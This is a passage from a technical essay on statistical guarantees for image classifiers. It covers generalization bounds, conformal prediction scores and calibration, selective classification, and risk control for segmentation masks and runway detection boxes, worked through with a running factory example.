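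This guarantee is not sound, however. The margin doesn't depend on the network, and with randomly placed regions it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. Suppose someone gives the ImageNet photographs random labels and trains a network until it has memorized them. Its training error is zero, so the formula puts its true error rate at no more than 36.65%, yet it will get 99.9% of new images wrong. The theorem requires only i.i.d. data and a bounded loss, and this example satisfies both, so the theorem can't be right as stated. The mistake is in a step of the proof that holds the trained network fixed and treats the training images as fresh draws, which they no longer are once the network has learned from them. If they were independent of the network, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.11 points from the same number of images.

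Bazinet and colleagues reach the installed network by a valid route, through a second network called a surrogate. The installed network can be wrong on an image only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of installed network ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

A Clopper-Pearson limit on unlabelled images kept out of training bounds the disagreement between the surrogate and the installed network. The surrogate's error needs a separate bound. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds, all for the same ResNet-18, which has a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. A noisy surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound gave an error bound of 28.13% for the installed network, and a compressed surrogate gave 35.06%. The best result, 17.36%, came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the images and testing it on the remaining labelled images. This is a test set bound, which has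 no complexity term.

The theory of training-set bounds contributed little even to the noisy and compressed surrogates. The noisy one had already trained on 60% or 70% of the images before the stage of training that the bound accounts for, and its KL term was only 1.62 nats in total. The compressed one had already trained on half of the images, and what it learned afterwards fitted into about 30 bytes and improved it only marginally, if at all.

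Göring and colleagues build a similar chain, and each link depends on held-out images:

1. Split the training images into five parts and train a network on four of them.
2. Classify each image in the fifth part by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the training images whose features in the network's last hidden layer are most similar. Count the errors.
3. On the same images, count how often this vote disagrees with the network trained on the four parts.
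4. On separate unlabelled images, count how often that network disagrees with the final one, trained on all five parts.
5. Turn each of the three rates into an upper limit with a kl bound, and add them.

The bound applies to the final network itself, without added noise or compression. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 13.0% and the test error is 4.7%. For the larger ResNet-50, the three observed rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the bound is 12.4%. The bound is much weaker when there are more classes, because all three rates go up. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 has a test error of 21.2% and a bound of 51.1%, while a small vision transformer has a test error of 37.1% and a bound of 99.3%.

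The guarantee doesn't need the nearest-neighbour vote. The labels in the fifth part are enough to measure how often the network trained on the other four is wrong. That rate can't exceed the sum of the rates from steps 2 and 3, so bounding it directly is never looser. CIFAR-10 also has labels for the 10,000 test images that step 4 treats as unlabelled. The final network gets 470 of them wrong, so the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its error rate is 5.1%.

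For ImageNet, Göring and colleagues do no training. They certify a nearest-neighbour classifier built on features from DINOv2, a published image network whose weights they leave unchanged. Of the 50,000 validation images, 40,000 serve as the neighbours and 10,000 as the test set. The classifier gets 20.9% of the test images wrong, and the bound is 23.1%. This is an ordinary test set bound with a small allowance for trying several numbers of neighbours, which helps explain why it is much tighter than the older ImageNet figures. The bound requires the features to be independent of the evaluation images.

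The same method gives an error bound of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of 10,000 photographs of the same thousand classes, where the observed error is 37.5%. The gap between error and bound grows from 2.2 points to 5.5, mostly because of sample size, although the paper attributes it to a harder setting. A fifth of ImageNet-V2 is 2,000 images, and putting 2,000 into the paper's formula reproduces the 43.0%. With 10,000 evaluation images and the same error rate, the gap would be 2.6 points. The bound is also not guaranteed to hold under distribution shift, because both the neighbours and the test images come from ImageNet-V2.

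### Do these bounds explain generalization?

Much of the interest in training-set bounds has been scientific, because a bound might explain why large networks usually do well on new images even though they can memorize their training images.

In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) doubt that PAC-Bayes explains generalisation well. They prove that, for most such bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. The architecture and the source of the images matter only through their effect on that distribution. A good bound therefore requires a prior that already favours good networks. With one common version of the bound, certifying a 1.5% error rate from 60,000 digits requires a prior that gives a probability of at least 5.3 × 10^(−12) to networks with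 less than 1.65% training error. That probability is small, but it is far higher than the probability that a classifier would do so well by guessing every digit, which is below 10^(−50,000).

When the prior comes from part of the training data, the bound doesn't explain why that first round of training worked, which is the main question. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also reexamined 14 published results of this kind. In 13 of them, a test set bound on the images not used for the prior would have been tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. Bazinet's experiment is consistent with this, since a posterior only 1.62 nats from its prior contains almost no new information.

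Zhang and Louis, who co-wrote *Escaping Parameter Space*, argued in a 2025 position paper that the quantities inside many bounds are fragile. For example, multiplying everything in a network's last layer by ten makes that layer's weights ten times as large but changes none of the network's answers. Standard training also tends to keep increasing the weights. Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound based on weight size for their ResNet-18, and it came to about 4 × 10^21 percent.

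The defenders' best answer is compression. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) uses a prior that favours short descriptions and can be fixed before anyone looks at the images. Random labels can't be compressed, so a network that has memorized them needs a long description and gets a useless bound. A network with a short description and few training errors must have found some regularity in the images. This argument seems right to a point, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that these bounds reflect something real about compressible networks, though they credit compression rather than PAC-Bayes. It also remains unexplained why ordinary training finds networks that compress so well.

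Göring and colleagues defend bounds as a diagnostic tool. As networks get wider, test error can fall, rise and then fall again. In their experiments with ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily, and the rise in test error came from disagreement between the nearest-neighbour vote and the network's final layer, which usefully locates the problem in that layer. They also read their house-number experiment as evidence that well-separated classes in the features cause generalization. But they measure separation by the nearest-neighbour error on images the network hasn't trained on. This is itself a kind of test error, so it is not very surprising that separation and generalization get worse together.

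### When to compute one

When thousands of labelled images can be held out from training, a test set bound is simpler and tighter than a PAC-Bayes bound, and it applies directly to the installed network. PAC-Bayes is most useful when labels are scarce.

Kim and colleagues used 100 labelled images per task only to learn how to mix seven versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model with about 88 million weights. Each version had already been adapted to some other task. With one mixing weight per version, the bound's complexity term is small however large the model is. On MNIST, one such mixture had a test error of 13.5% and a bound of 36.0%. Using a separate mixing weight for each layer cut the test error to 11.3% but made the bound vacuous. Training the prior on half the images and then training the posterior to minimize the bound brought the bound down to 30.9%, with a test error of 11.7%.

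These bounds apply to a system that draws new mixing weights for every image. A team that wants a fixed model can restrict the weights to a short list of values, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

In their comparison, which used one weight per version, PAC-Bayes usually gave a tighter bound than training on half the labels and testing on the other half, but it won't always. If a team trained on 50 of the MNIST images and got 8 of the other 50 wrong, the Clopper-Pearson limit would be 27%, below the 30.9%. It is worth computing both bounds, and a team may report the smaller one if it allots δ/2 to each.

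The disagreement bound is also useful when a team replaces a model it has already tested. Suppose the factory's classifier made 500 errors on 10,000 test parts, and the engineers now want a version with coarsely rounded weights that runs on a cheaper camera. They photograph another 10,000 random parts, leave them unlabelled, and find that the two versions disagree on 20. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the old model's error rate is at most 5.45% and the disagreement rate is at most 0.31%. Adding the two limits shows, with 95% confidence, that the new version errs on at most about 5.8% of parts.

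## Conformal prediction for image classifiers

A factory that knows its classifier errs on at most 5.8% of parts still doesn't know which parts those are. Conformal prediction helps by returning several bins for a doubtful part and, usually, one bin for a clear one. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the engineers divide their labelled images between training and calibration. Once they have a finished classifier and n calibration images, they take four steps:

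1. Choose a nonconformity score, such as one minus the softmax probability of a label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For each new image, score every possible label and return all the labels that score at or below the threshold.

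Suppose the factory has 19 calibration photographs and wants 90% coverage. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The 19 scores, in order, are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.60, **0.81**, 0.94

so a bin enters the set if its score is at most 0.81, which means a softmax probability of at least 0.19. For a new photograph, the classifier gives "scratched" a probability of 0.48, "cracked" 0.27, "dented" 0.14, "sound" 0.08 and "misshapen" 0.03. Only the first two are high enough, and the system returns "scratched or cracked".

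### Why the coverage holds

The new photograph's true bin also has a score, although nobody knows yet which of the five bins is the true one. If the new photograph and the 19 calibration photographs are exchangeable, and the engineers fixed the classifier and the score without using any of them, then the 20 true-label scores are also exchangeable. Assume for now that no two of these scores are equal. The new photograph's true-label score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the sorted order. The set contains the true bin exactly when this score is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it takes one of the first 18 positions. This has probability 18/20, so the coverage is 90%.

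For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

The extra 1 in the formula matters when there are few images. With 10 calibration images and a 90% coverage target, the formula sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score, which gives 91% coverage. Without the extra 1, the threshold would be the 9th smallest score, which gives only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than 9 images, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all five bins.

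The proof works for any classifier that was not trained on the calibration images. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) deliberately violated this condition. They adapted models to nine medical tasks with a few labelled images per class, then calibrated on the same images. Coverage fell below the target because a model gives the label of an image it was fitted to a lower score than it would give the correct label of a new image.

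### Three ways to score a label

The score in the example is called LAC, after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). It gives the smallest sets on average if the softmax probabilities are correct. However, Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups of images too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS), from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), are meant to spread the coverage more evenly. With perfect probabilities, one could add labels from the most likely downwards until their total reached 90%. Real probabilities are imperfect, so APS uses the running total as a score and lets the calibration images decide where to stop. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the list. If p(y) is the probability of label y, and ρ(y) is the total probability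 of all labels ranked above it, the three scores are

LAC: 1 − p(y)

APS: ρ(y) + u × p(y)

RAPS: ρ(y) + u × p(y) + λ × max(0, rank of y − k)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each image, which keeps the coverage from overshooting the target. The user chooses λ, the size of the penalty, and k, the rank after which it starts. The table shows all three scores for the new photograph, with u = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and k = 1. Each score needs its own threshold from the 19 calibration photographs. The bold entries are in the prediction set.

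| Bin | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched | 0.48 | **0.52** | **0.240** | **0.240** |
| Cracked | 0.27 | **0.73** | **0.615** | **0.715** |
| Dented | 0.14 | **​**0.86 | **0.820** | 1.020 |
| Sound | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.930 | 1.230 |
| Misshapen | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 1.385 |
| Threshold | | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

APS adds "dented", and the penalty in RAPS removes it again. All three methods have the same 90% guarantee.

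With a thousand classes, the differences between methods are much larger. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAPS and compared it with APS on ImageNet at 90% coverage. For ResNet-152, a classifier with 78.3% accuracy, the average set had 10.4 labels under APS and 2.11 under RAPS. Returning a fixed number of top labels required 2.63 on average. For Inception, a weaker network, the averages were 89.1 for APS and 5.32 for RAPS. APS produces large sets because the order of the unlikely classes is mostly random. When the true label of a calibration image is among them, APS has to set a threshold high enough to include it, and that threshold lets hundreds of irrelevant labels into other sets.

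A heavy penalty makes coverage uneven. With λ = 1, no set for ResNet-152 had more than five labels, but sets of four or five contained the true label only 83% of the time. Higher coverage on easy images kept the overall rate on target. APS had the opposite problem, with 97% coverage for sets of more than 100 labels and 88% for sets of one label or none. A light penalty, with λ between 0.001 and 0.01, gave the most even coverage, so minimizing the average set size is a poor way to choose λ.

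Sets also grow quickly as α shrinks. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports average set sizes of 2.5 labels at 90% coverage, 5.6 at 95% and 37.8 at 99%, using RAPS with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Labeling errors in ImageNet probably account for part of this growth. The guarantee is for the recorded label, so even when that label is wrong, the set counts as correct only if it includes it.

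Newer models can still produce large prediction sets, even when they are accurate. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, tested models that classify an image by matching it to a written description of each class. At 95% coverage on ImageNet, ordinary conformal prediction produced sets averaging 4.4 labels for MobileCLIP2-S2 (75.8% accurate) and 10.9 for SigLIP2-SO400M/16 (75.1%). Accuracy depends only on the top label, but set size also depends on how far down the model's ranking the true label falls when the top one is wrong.

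### How many calibration images to use

Once a factory has calibrated, its actual coverage is a fixed number that it can't observe, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied how that number varies from one calibration set to another. For i.i.d. images without tied scores, it follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

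To see why, replace each calibration score with the share of all future images whose true label scores lower. These shares are n independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, so it is simply one of the n numbers in sorted order, and the Beta distribution describes how such a number varies. At α = 0.1 this gives:

| Calibration images | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
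|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 999 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

The factory's 19 photographs were enough for a valid guarantee, but one factory in five that calibrated this way would have coverage below 85%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues observed the same spread in practice (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). They trained a classifier to recognize nine tissue types in small patches of colon images, then calibrated it many times on separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches. Average coverage was above 90% at every size, but with 10 patches, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%, almost exactly the share that the Beta distribution predicts. They argue that saying the guarantee holds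 for a calibration set of any size falsely reassures hospitals, because a hospital calibrates once for many patients. Their calibration and test patches also came from one collection. If a hospital's patches come in groups from the same patients, its coverage could vary more than the table shows.

To get the stronger guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration images, a hospital or factory takes a slightly later position in the sorted list. The right position, r, is the smallest for which

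P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − r ) ≤ δ

With 1,000 images, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 916th. This is the Clopper-Pearson calculation again, since 84 misses in 1,000 images give a 95% upper limit of just under 10%. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that tied scores can't lower the coverage below what the Beta distribution describes, so the stronger guarantee doesn't require distinct scores.

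Alternatively, a team can keep the usual threshold and claim lower coverage. With 1,000 images, the 901st score gives at least 88.4% coverage with 95% confidence. With 10 images, the exact figure is 74%. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) presents an older version of this result based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only 86.1% for 1,000 images.

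The stronger guarantee seems useful even without the very large calibration sets that Kladny and colleagues consider necessary. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires at least 29 calibration images, and 200 are enough for a reasonable result. With 200, the threshold moves from the 181st smallest score to the 188th, which raises average coverage from 90% to 93.5% and makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

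### Getting smaller sets from the same classifier

Test-time augmentation, which classifies several altered copies of each image and combines the results, can shrink prediction sets without retraining the model. Shanmugam and colleagues used 12 alterations, including flips, small rotations and changes in contrast. They used 20% of the labelled images to learn how much weight to give each copy and the other 80% to set the conformal threshold. Keeping the two groups separate preserves the guarantee because the weighted combination is already fixed when the threshold is set.

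For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, augmentation cut the average RAPS set from 5.6 labels to 4.9 at 95% coverage, and from 37.8 to 31.2 at 99%. At 99%, ResNet-101 with augmentation also had smaller sets than the larger ResNet-152 without it. Only 3% of the sets that shrank belonged to images whose top label went from wrong to right. More often, a true label far down the list moved up, for example from 200th place to 100th, so the threshold could admit fewer labels. Each extra copy of an image requires another run of the classifier. The gains were also inconsistent on a bird dataset with only 2,827 labelled images to divide between the two purposes.

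Zeng and colleagues use variation in the model's scores. For CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, they had GPT-4.1 write several paraphrases of each class description and scored each image against all of them. A class that ranks near the top under every paraphrase gets a better score than one that ranks there only occasionally. This "empirical Bayes" score estimates how likely a class is to belong among the top ones, given how much its scores vary. On ImageNet at 95% coverage, the average prediction set shrank from 10.1 labels to 5.7.

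Much of that improvement came from using several paraphrases, because simply averaging their scores reduced the set size to 6.9. The method also helps less with more accurate models. Across eight newer models, it reduced set size by 33.5% for the least accurate and 4.0% for the most accurate, compared with ordinary conformal prediction. For the most accurate model, it was only 0.4% better than averaging, so a team with a strong model has little reason to use it instead.

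### Using every labelled image twice

Full conformal prediction is older than the split version and doesn't need separate training and calibration images. For a new image, it tries each possible label in turn:

1. Add the new image to the n labelled images, with the candidate label attached.
2. Train the classifier on all n + 1.
3. Compute the scores of the n labelled images, and find the threshold as before.
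4. Keep the candidate label if its own score is at or below that threshold.

When the candidate label is the true one, the new image is one of n + 1 exchangeable training images, and the rank argument applies again, provided the training method does not depend on their order. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because each new ImageNet photograph would require a thousand rounds of training.

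Large pretrained models have made full conformal prediction practical, since a team can leave the network unchanged and refit only a small classifier on its features. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues did this for their medical tasks, which had 4 to 19 classes. Their prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction on the unadapted models, at similar coverage. The reduction came largely from adapting the model, which raised average accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. Full conformal prediction let them use the same few images for both adaptation and calibration.

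In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) extended the approach to ImageNet. They estimate that refitting the small classifier by ordinary gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per image. A faster way of updating it reduces this to a third of a second. Using a fast conformal predictor to discard unlikely labels before trying the rest brings the time down to about 30 milliseconds. For 90% coverage, the first stage may lose the true label 0.5% of the time and the second 9.5%, so by the union bound the total error is at most 10%.

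Over 11 datasets, with a calibration set averaging 16 images per class, coverage was steadier than with split conformal prediction. It was at least 89.5%, against a target of 90%, in 81.8% of runs, compared with 77.1% for split conformal prediction. The median set size was slightly smaller (1.9 labels instead of 2.1), but the mean was slightly larger (2.3 instead of 2.2). The formal guarantee doesn't cover the fast update, which only approximates a full refit, although the difference was negligible in the tests. Because the gain is so modest, split conformal prediction is still the better default for a team that can get a few hundred more labels.

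### Two classes, and sets with one label

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that prediction sets are of little use when there are few classes, an objection that applies well beyond medicine. If a doctor wants to know whether a lesion is benign or malignant, the set "benign or malignant" adds nothing. In their test on photographs of skin lesions, the classifier distinguished seven conditions, but at high coverage most of the sets included both benign and malignant conditions.

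This objection is largely right. One of their classifiers detects tumours in tissue images with 97.6% accuracy, so its single answers already exceed 90% coverage. Asking for 90% would add no information and could produce empty sets under LAC. Asking for 99% would require giving both labels to at least 1.4% of the images. Sending those images to a pathologist is a sensible use of the method, but a threshold on the classifier's confidence would identify them too.

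Mehrtens and colleagues also object to trusting a classifier whenever its set contains a single label. Coverage is averaged over sets of all sizes, so they point out that a two-class system could reach 90% coverage by returning both classes for 90% of images and a single wrong class for the other 10%. Every single-label answer would then be wrong. In their experiment on skin lesions, coverage for single-label sets was above the target, but in the ImageNet results for APS, coverage for sets of one label or none was slightly below it.

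Conformal prediction only weakly limits how often single-label answers are wrong. A wrong single-label answer always counts as a miss, so at most a share α of all images can get one, on average over calibration sets. If half of the images get a single label and α = 0.1, up to 20% of those labels could be wrong, which is rarely good enough for a system that acts on them without review.

Selective classification is the right tool for this purpose. The classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a way to set the threshold using i.i.d. calibration images so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the answered images is at most α. The team fixes a list of thresholds in advance, from strict to lenient. At each one, it counts the calibration images the classifier would answer and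 the errors among them, then computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate. It stops at the first threshold whose limit is above α and uses the one before it.

Suppose the factory wants at most 1% errors among the parts sorted automatically, with δ = 0.05. Its classifier made 40 errors on 2,000 calibration parts, which break down as follows:

| Confidence at least | Parts answered | Errors | 95% upper limit |
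|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 3 | 0.65% |
| 0.8 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.96% |
| 0.7 | 1,700 | 14 | 1.29% |

The factory sets the threshold at 0.8. The classifier then sorts about three quarters of the parts, and an inspector looks at the rest.

The factory stops at the first threshold that fails its test, so it can choose one with a true error rate above 1% only if the first such threshold on the list passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the factory doesn't have to divide δ by the number of thresholds, as it would if it tried them all and chose the best. The strictest threshold must still leave enough images to test, because a limit of 1% requires 299 answered images even with no errors.

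A stricter threshold therefore doesn't always give a better guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to their two medical datasets, the accuracy they could guarantee rose at first as the classifier declined more images, then fell because too few calibration images remained. For the tumour classifier, they could guarantee higher accuracies with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

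## Guarantees for boxes, masks and restored images

The factory's second model produces a mask that marks the damaged pixels on each part. Its guarantee limits a loss, the share of damaged pixels that the mask misses, instead of the chance of missing the right label.

Suppose the engineers have 500 calibration photographs of damaged parts, each with a hand-drawn mask, and can tolerate missing 10% of the damaged pixels. The model gives every pixel a probability of being damaged, and its mask includes the pixels with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The engineers have to choose λ, and raising it enlarges the mask.

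### Conformal risk control

Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration image i, and B the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a share. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the new image, whose loss nobody knows yet. With 500 images and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration images can be as high as 9.8%. The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* has three steps:

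1. Imagine someone who can also see the new image's loss, and who picks the smallest λ for which the average over all n + 1 images is at most α.
2. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the images. If they are exchangeable, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α.
3. The engineers assume the worst loss for the new image, so their λ is at least as large. If the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss at their λ is also at most α.

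If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the split conformal threshold. In general, the loss must have a ceiling B, never rise as λ rises, and be at most α at the most cautious setting. For smoothly varying losses and i.i.d. images, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 9.6% here. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind, but the possible gain is small with a smooth loss and 500 images.

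Many useful losses rise with λ at some point. Detection and segmentation benchmarks often use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose 100 pixels are damaged and the mask has 100 pixels, 80 of them correct. The IoU is 80/120, or 67%. Enlarging the mask to 400 pixels that include all the damage cuts the missed share to zero but lowers the IoU to 25%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for losses that can rise with λ, the rule can fail completely, with an expected loss close to B whatever the value of α.

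One way to restore the guarantee is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any higher one, but this makes the outputs much too cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable when one image is left out, and the second shows that stability limits the risk. The second step also applies to non-monotone losses if the procedure is stable.

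### Limits that hold for most calibration sets

The risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues give the stronger guarantee, which specifies both α and δ. The engineers compute an upper confidence limit on the risk at each λ, then choose the smallest λ for which the limit is below α at that λ and at every larger one.

The engineers don't need a union bound over all values of λ. The true risk never rises with λ, so they can choose too small a λ only if the confidence limit is wrong at the value where the true risk falls to α. The method requires i.i.d. images, outputs that only grow with λ, and a loss that never rises as the outputs grow. The loss must also be bounded, or its distribution restricted in some other way, because no useful finite-sample limit exists for arbitrary unbounded losses.

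Learn then Test drops the requirement that the loss be monotone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of setting as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate settings in advance. Each can combine several numbers, such as a confidence threshold and a mask threshold.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. A small p-value means that such a low observed loss would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.
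3. Keep the settings that pass a correction for multiple testing at level δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them have a risk of at most α, so the engineers can choose whichever they like best.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses the simplest p-value, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. When the observed loss R̂ is below α, this p-value is e^(−2n(α − R̂)²). The Bonferroni correction, an application of the union bound, compares each p-value with δ divided by the number of settings. If the engineers instead test the settings in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, they can compare each p-value with δ itself. They used this fixed-order method to set the confidence threshold for the factory's selective classifier.

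Here are the results for the mask task, with δ = 0.05 for the high-probability methods:

| Procedure | Condition on the loss | What stays below 10% | Highest observed loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Bounded, never rises with λ | Risk averaged over calibration sets | 9.8% |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, Hoeffding | Bounded, never rises with λ | Risk, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 4.5% |
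| Learn then Test, Hoeffding, fixed order | Bounded | Risk, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 4.5% |
| Learn then Test, Hoeffding, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds | Bounded | Risk, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 1.3% |

Much of the gap between 9.8% and 4.5% comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for far more variation than most masks show. The kl bound would allow an observed loss of 6.9%. For losses that aren't just 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which adapts to the variance of the losses. If the missed share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across images, that bound would allow an observed loss of roughly 8%. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration images for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

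All these procedures limit an average over images. A model could meet the 10% limit with nine perfect masks and one that misses all the damage. The loss can also be low when a mask misses a small defect. If a part has a dent of 950 pixels and a crack of 50, a mask that covers the dent but misses the crack has a loss of only 5%. For their test on gut polyps, Bates and colleagues therefore computed the missed share of each polyp separately and averaged those shares within the image. Computed this way, the loss for the missed crack would be 50%. Their masks met the limit and were, on average, about as large as the polyps.

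False alarms need a separate limit. The share of marked pixels that are defect-free can rise or fall as the mask grows, so bounding it requires Learn then Test or a monotone version of the loss. According to *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, earlier work had applied conformal risk control to this share as well as to missed pixels. The conformal risk control theorem covers that use only if the loss is monotone.

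### A box around a runway

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, worked on a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Later stages crop the image to the predicted box, locate the runway's corners and estimate the aircraft's position, which becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. The box therefore has to contain the whole runway. They trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images and calibrated the boxes in four steps:

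1. Match each true box with a predicted box, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing. This is easy here because each image has only one runway.
2. For each pair, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on the left, top, right and bottom.
3. For each side, sort the n errors and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/4)⌉ as the margin.
4. On a new image, move each side of the predicted box outwards by its margin.

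Dividing α by four is a Bonferroni correction. With α = 0.3, each side of the box may cut off part of the runway in at most 7.5% of cases, and the whole box in at most 30%.

An additive margin is a fixed number of pixels, and a multiplicative margin is a fixed share of the predicted box's width or height. Zouzou and colleagues tried both on a mixture of real and synthetic images:

| Detector and margin | Runway fully inside the box | Average margin | mAP | Conformal mAP |
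|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | | | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, none | | | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7% | 52.7% |

Coverage was above the 70% target in every case. The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which no two sides ever fail on the same image. If the four sides failed independently, coverage would be 73.2%, and it would be higher if they tended to fail together. Taking the largest of the four errors as a single score for the box would avoid the correction, and ordinary conformal prediction would then give coverage very close to 70%. The same margin would apply to every side unless the errors were scaled first.

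The margins of 8.8 and 12.2 pixels come from the same detector, so the difference between them must come from the type of margin, although Zouzou and colleagues interpret larger margins as a sign of lower model confidence. A multiplicative margin adds many pixels to a large, nearby runway and few to a distant one. An additive margin adds the same number of pixels whatever the size of the box, so it can greatly enlarge a small one. For example, adding 9 pixels to each side of a 20-by-20-pixel box gives an IoU of just 28% with the original. This probably explains why additive margins reduced the ordinary mAP more.

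Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for detectors. It averages precision, the share of detections that are correct, over different levels of recall, the share of true objects found. A detection normally counts as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold such as 50%. Conformal mAP also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box. The unadjusted detectors' boxes almost never did, despite the detectors' excellent ordinary scores. Often they cut off only a thin strip. When Zouzou and colleagues varied the share of the runway that the box had to contain from 80% to 100% and averaged the results, YOLOv5 scored 46.9% without any margin.

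Conformal mAP is a measurement with no guarantee of its own, and it depends heavily on the chosen α. Suppose each image has one detection, and 76% of the boxes contain the runway, regardless of the detector's confidence. Precision is then about 76% at every recall level up to 76%, and zero beyond that, so the score is about 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. The four calibrated detectors all scored within three points of the square of their coverage. A smaller α would raise the score without improving the detector, so conformal mAP is useful for comparing detectors only at the same α.

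Coverage of 70% is also far too low for landing an aircraft. A 99% target would allow each side to fail in only 0.25% of cases. It would need at least 399 calibration images, and the most extreme errors would set the margins.

### Objects the detector never finds

The runway margins come from matched pairs of boxes, so a runway that the detector misses completely has no effect on them. If a detector finds 80% of runways and its enlarged boxes contain 75% of those, the landing software gets a complete runway in only 60% of images. The margins also don't account for wrong classes or boxes around things that aren't runways.

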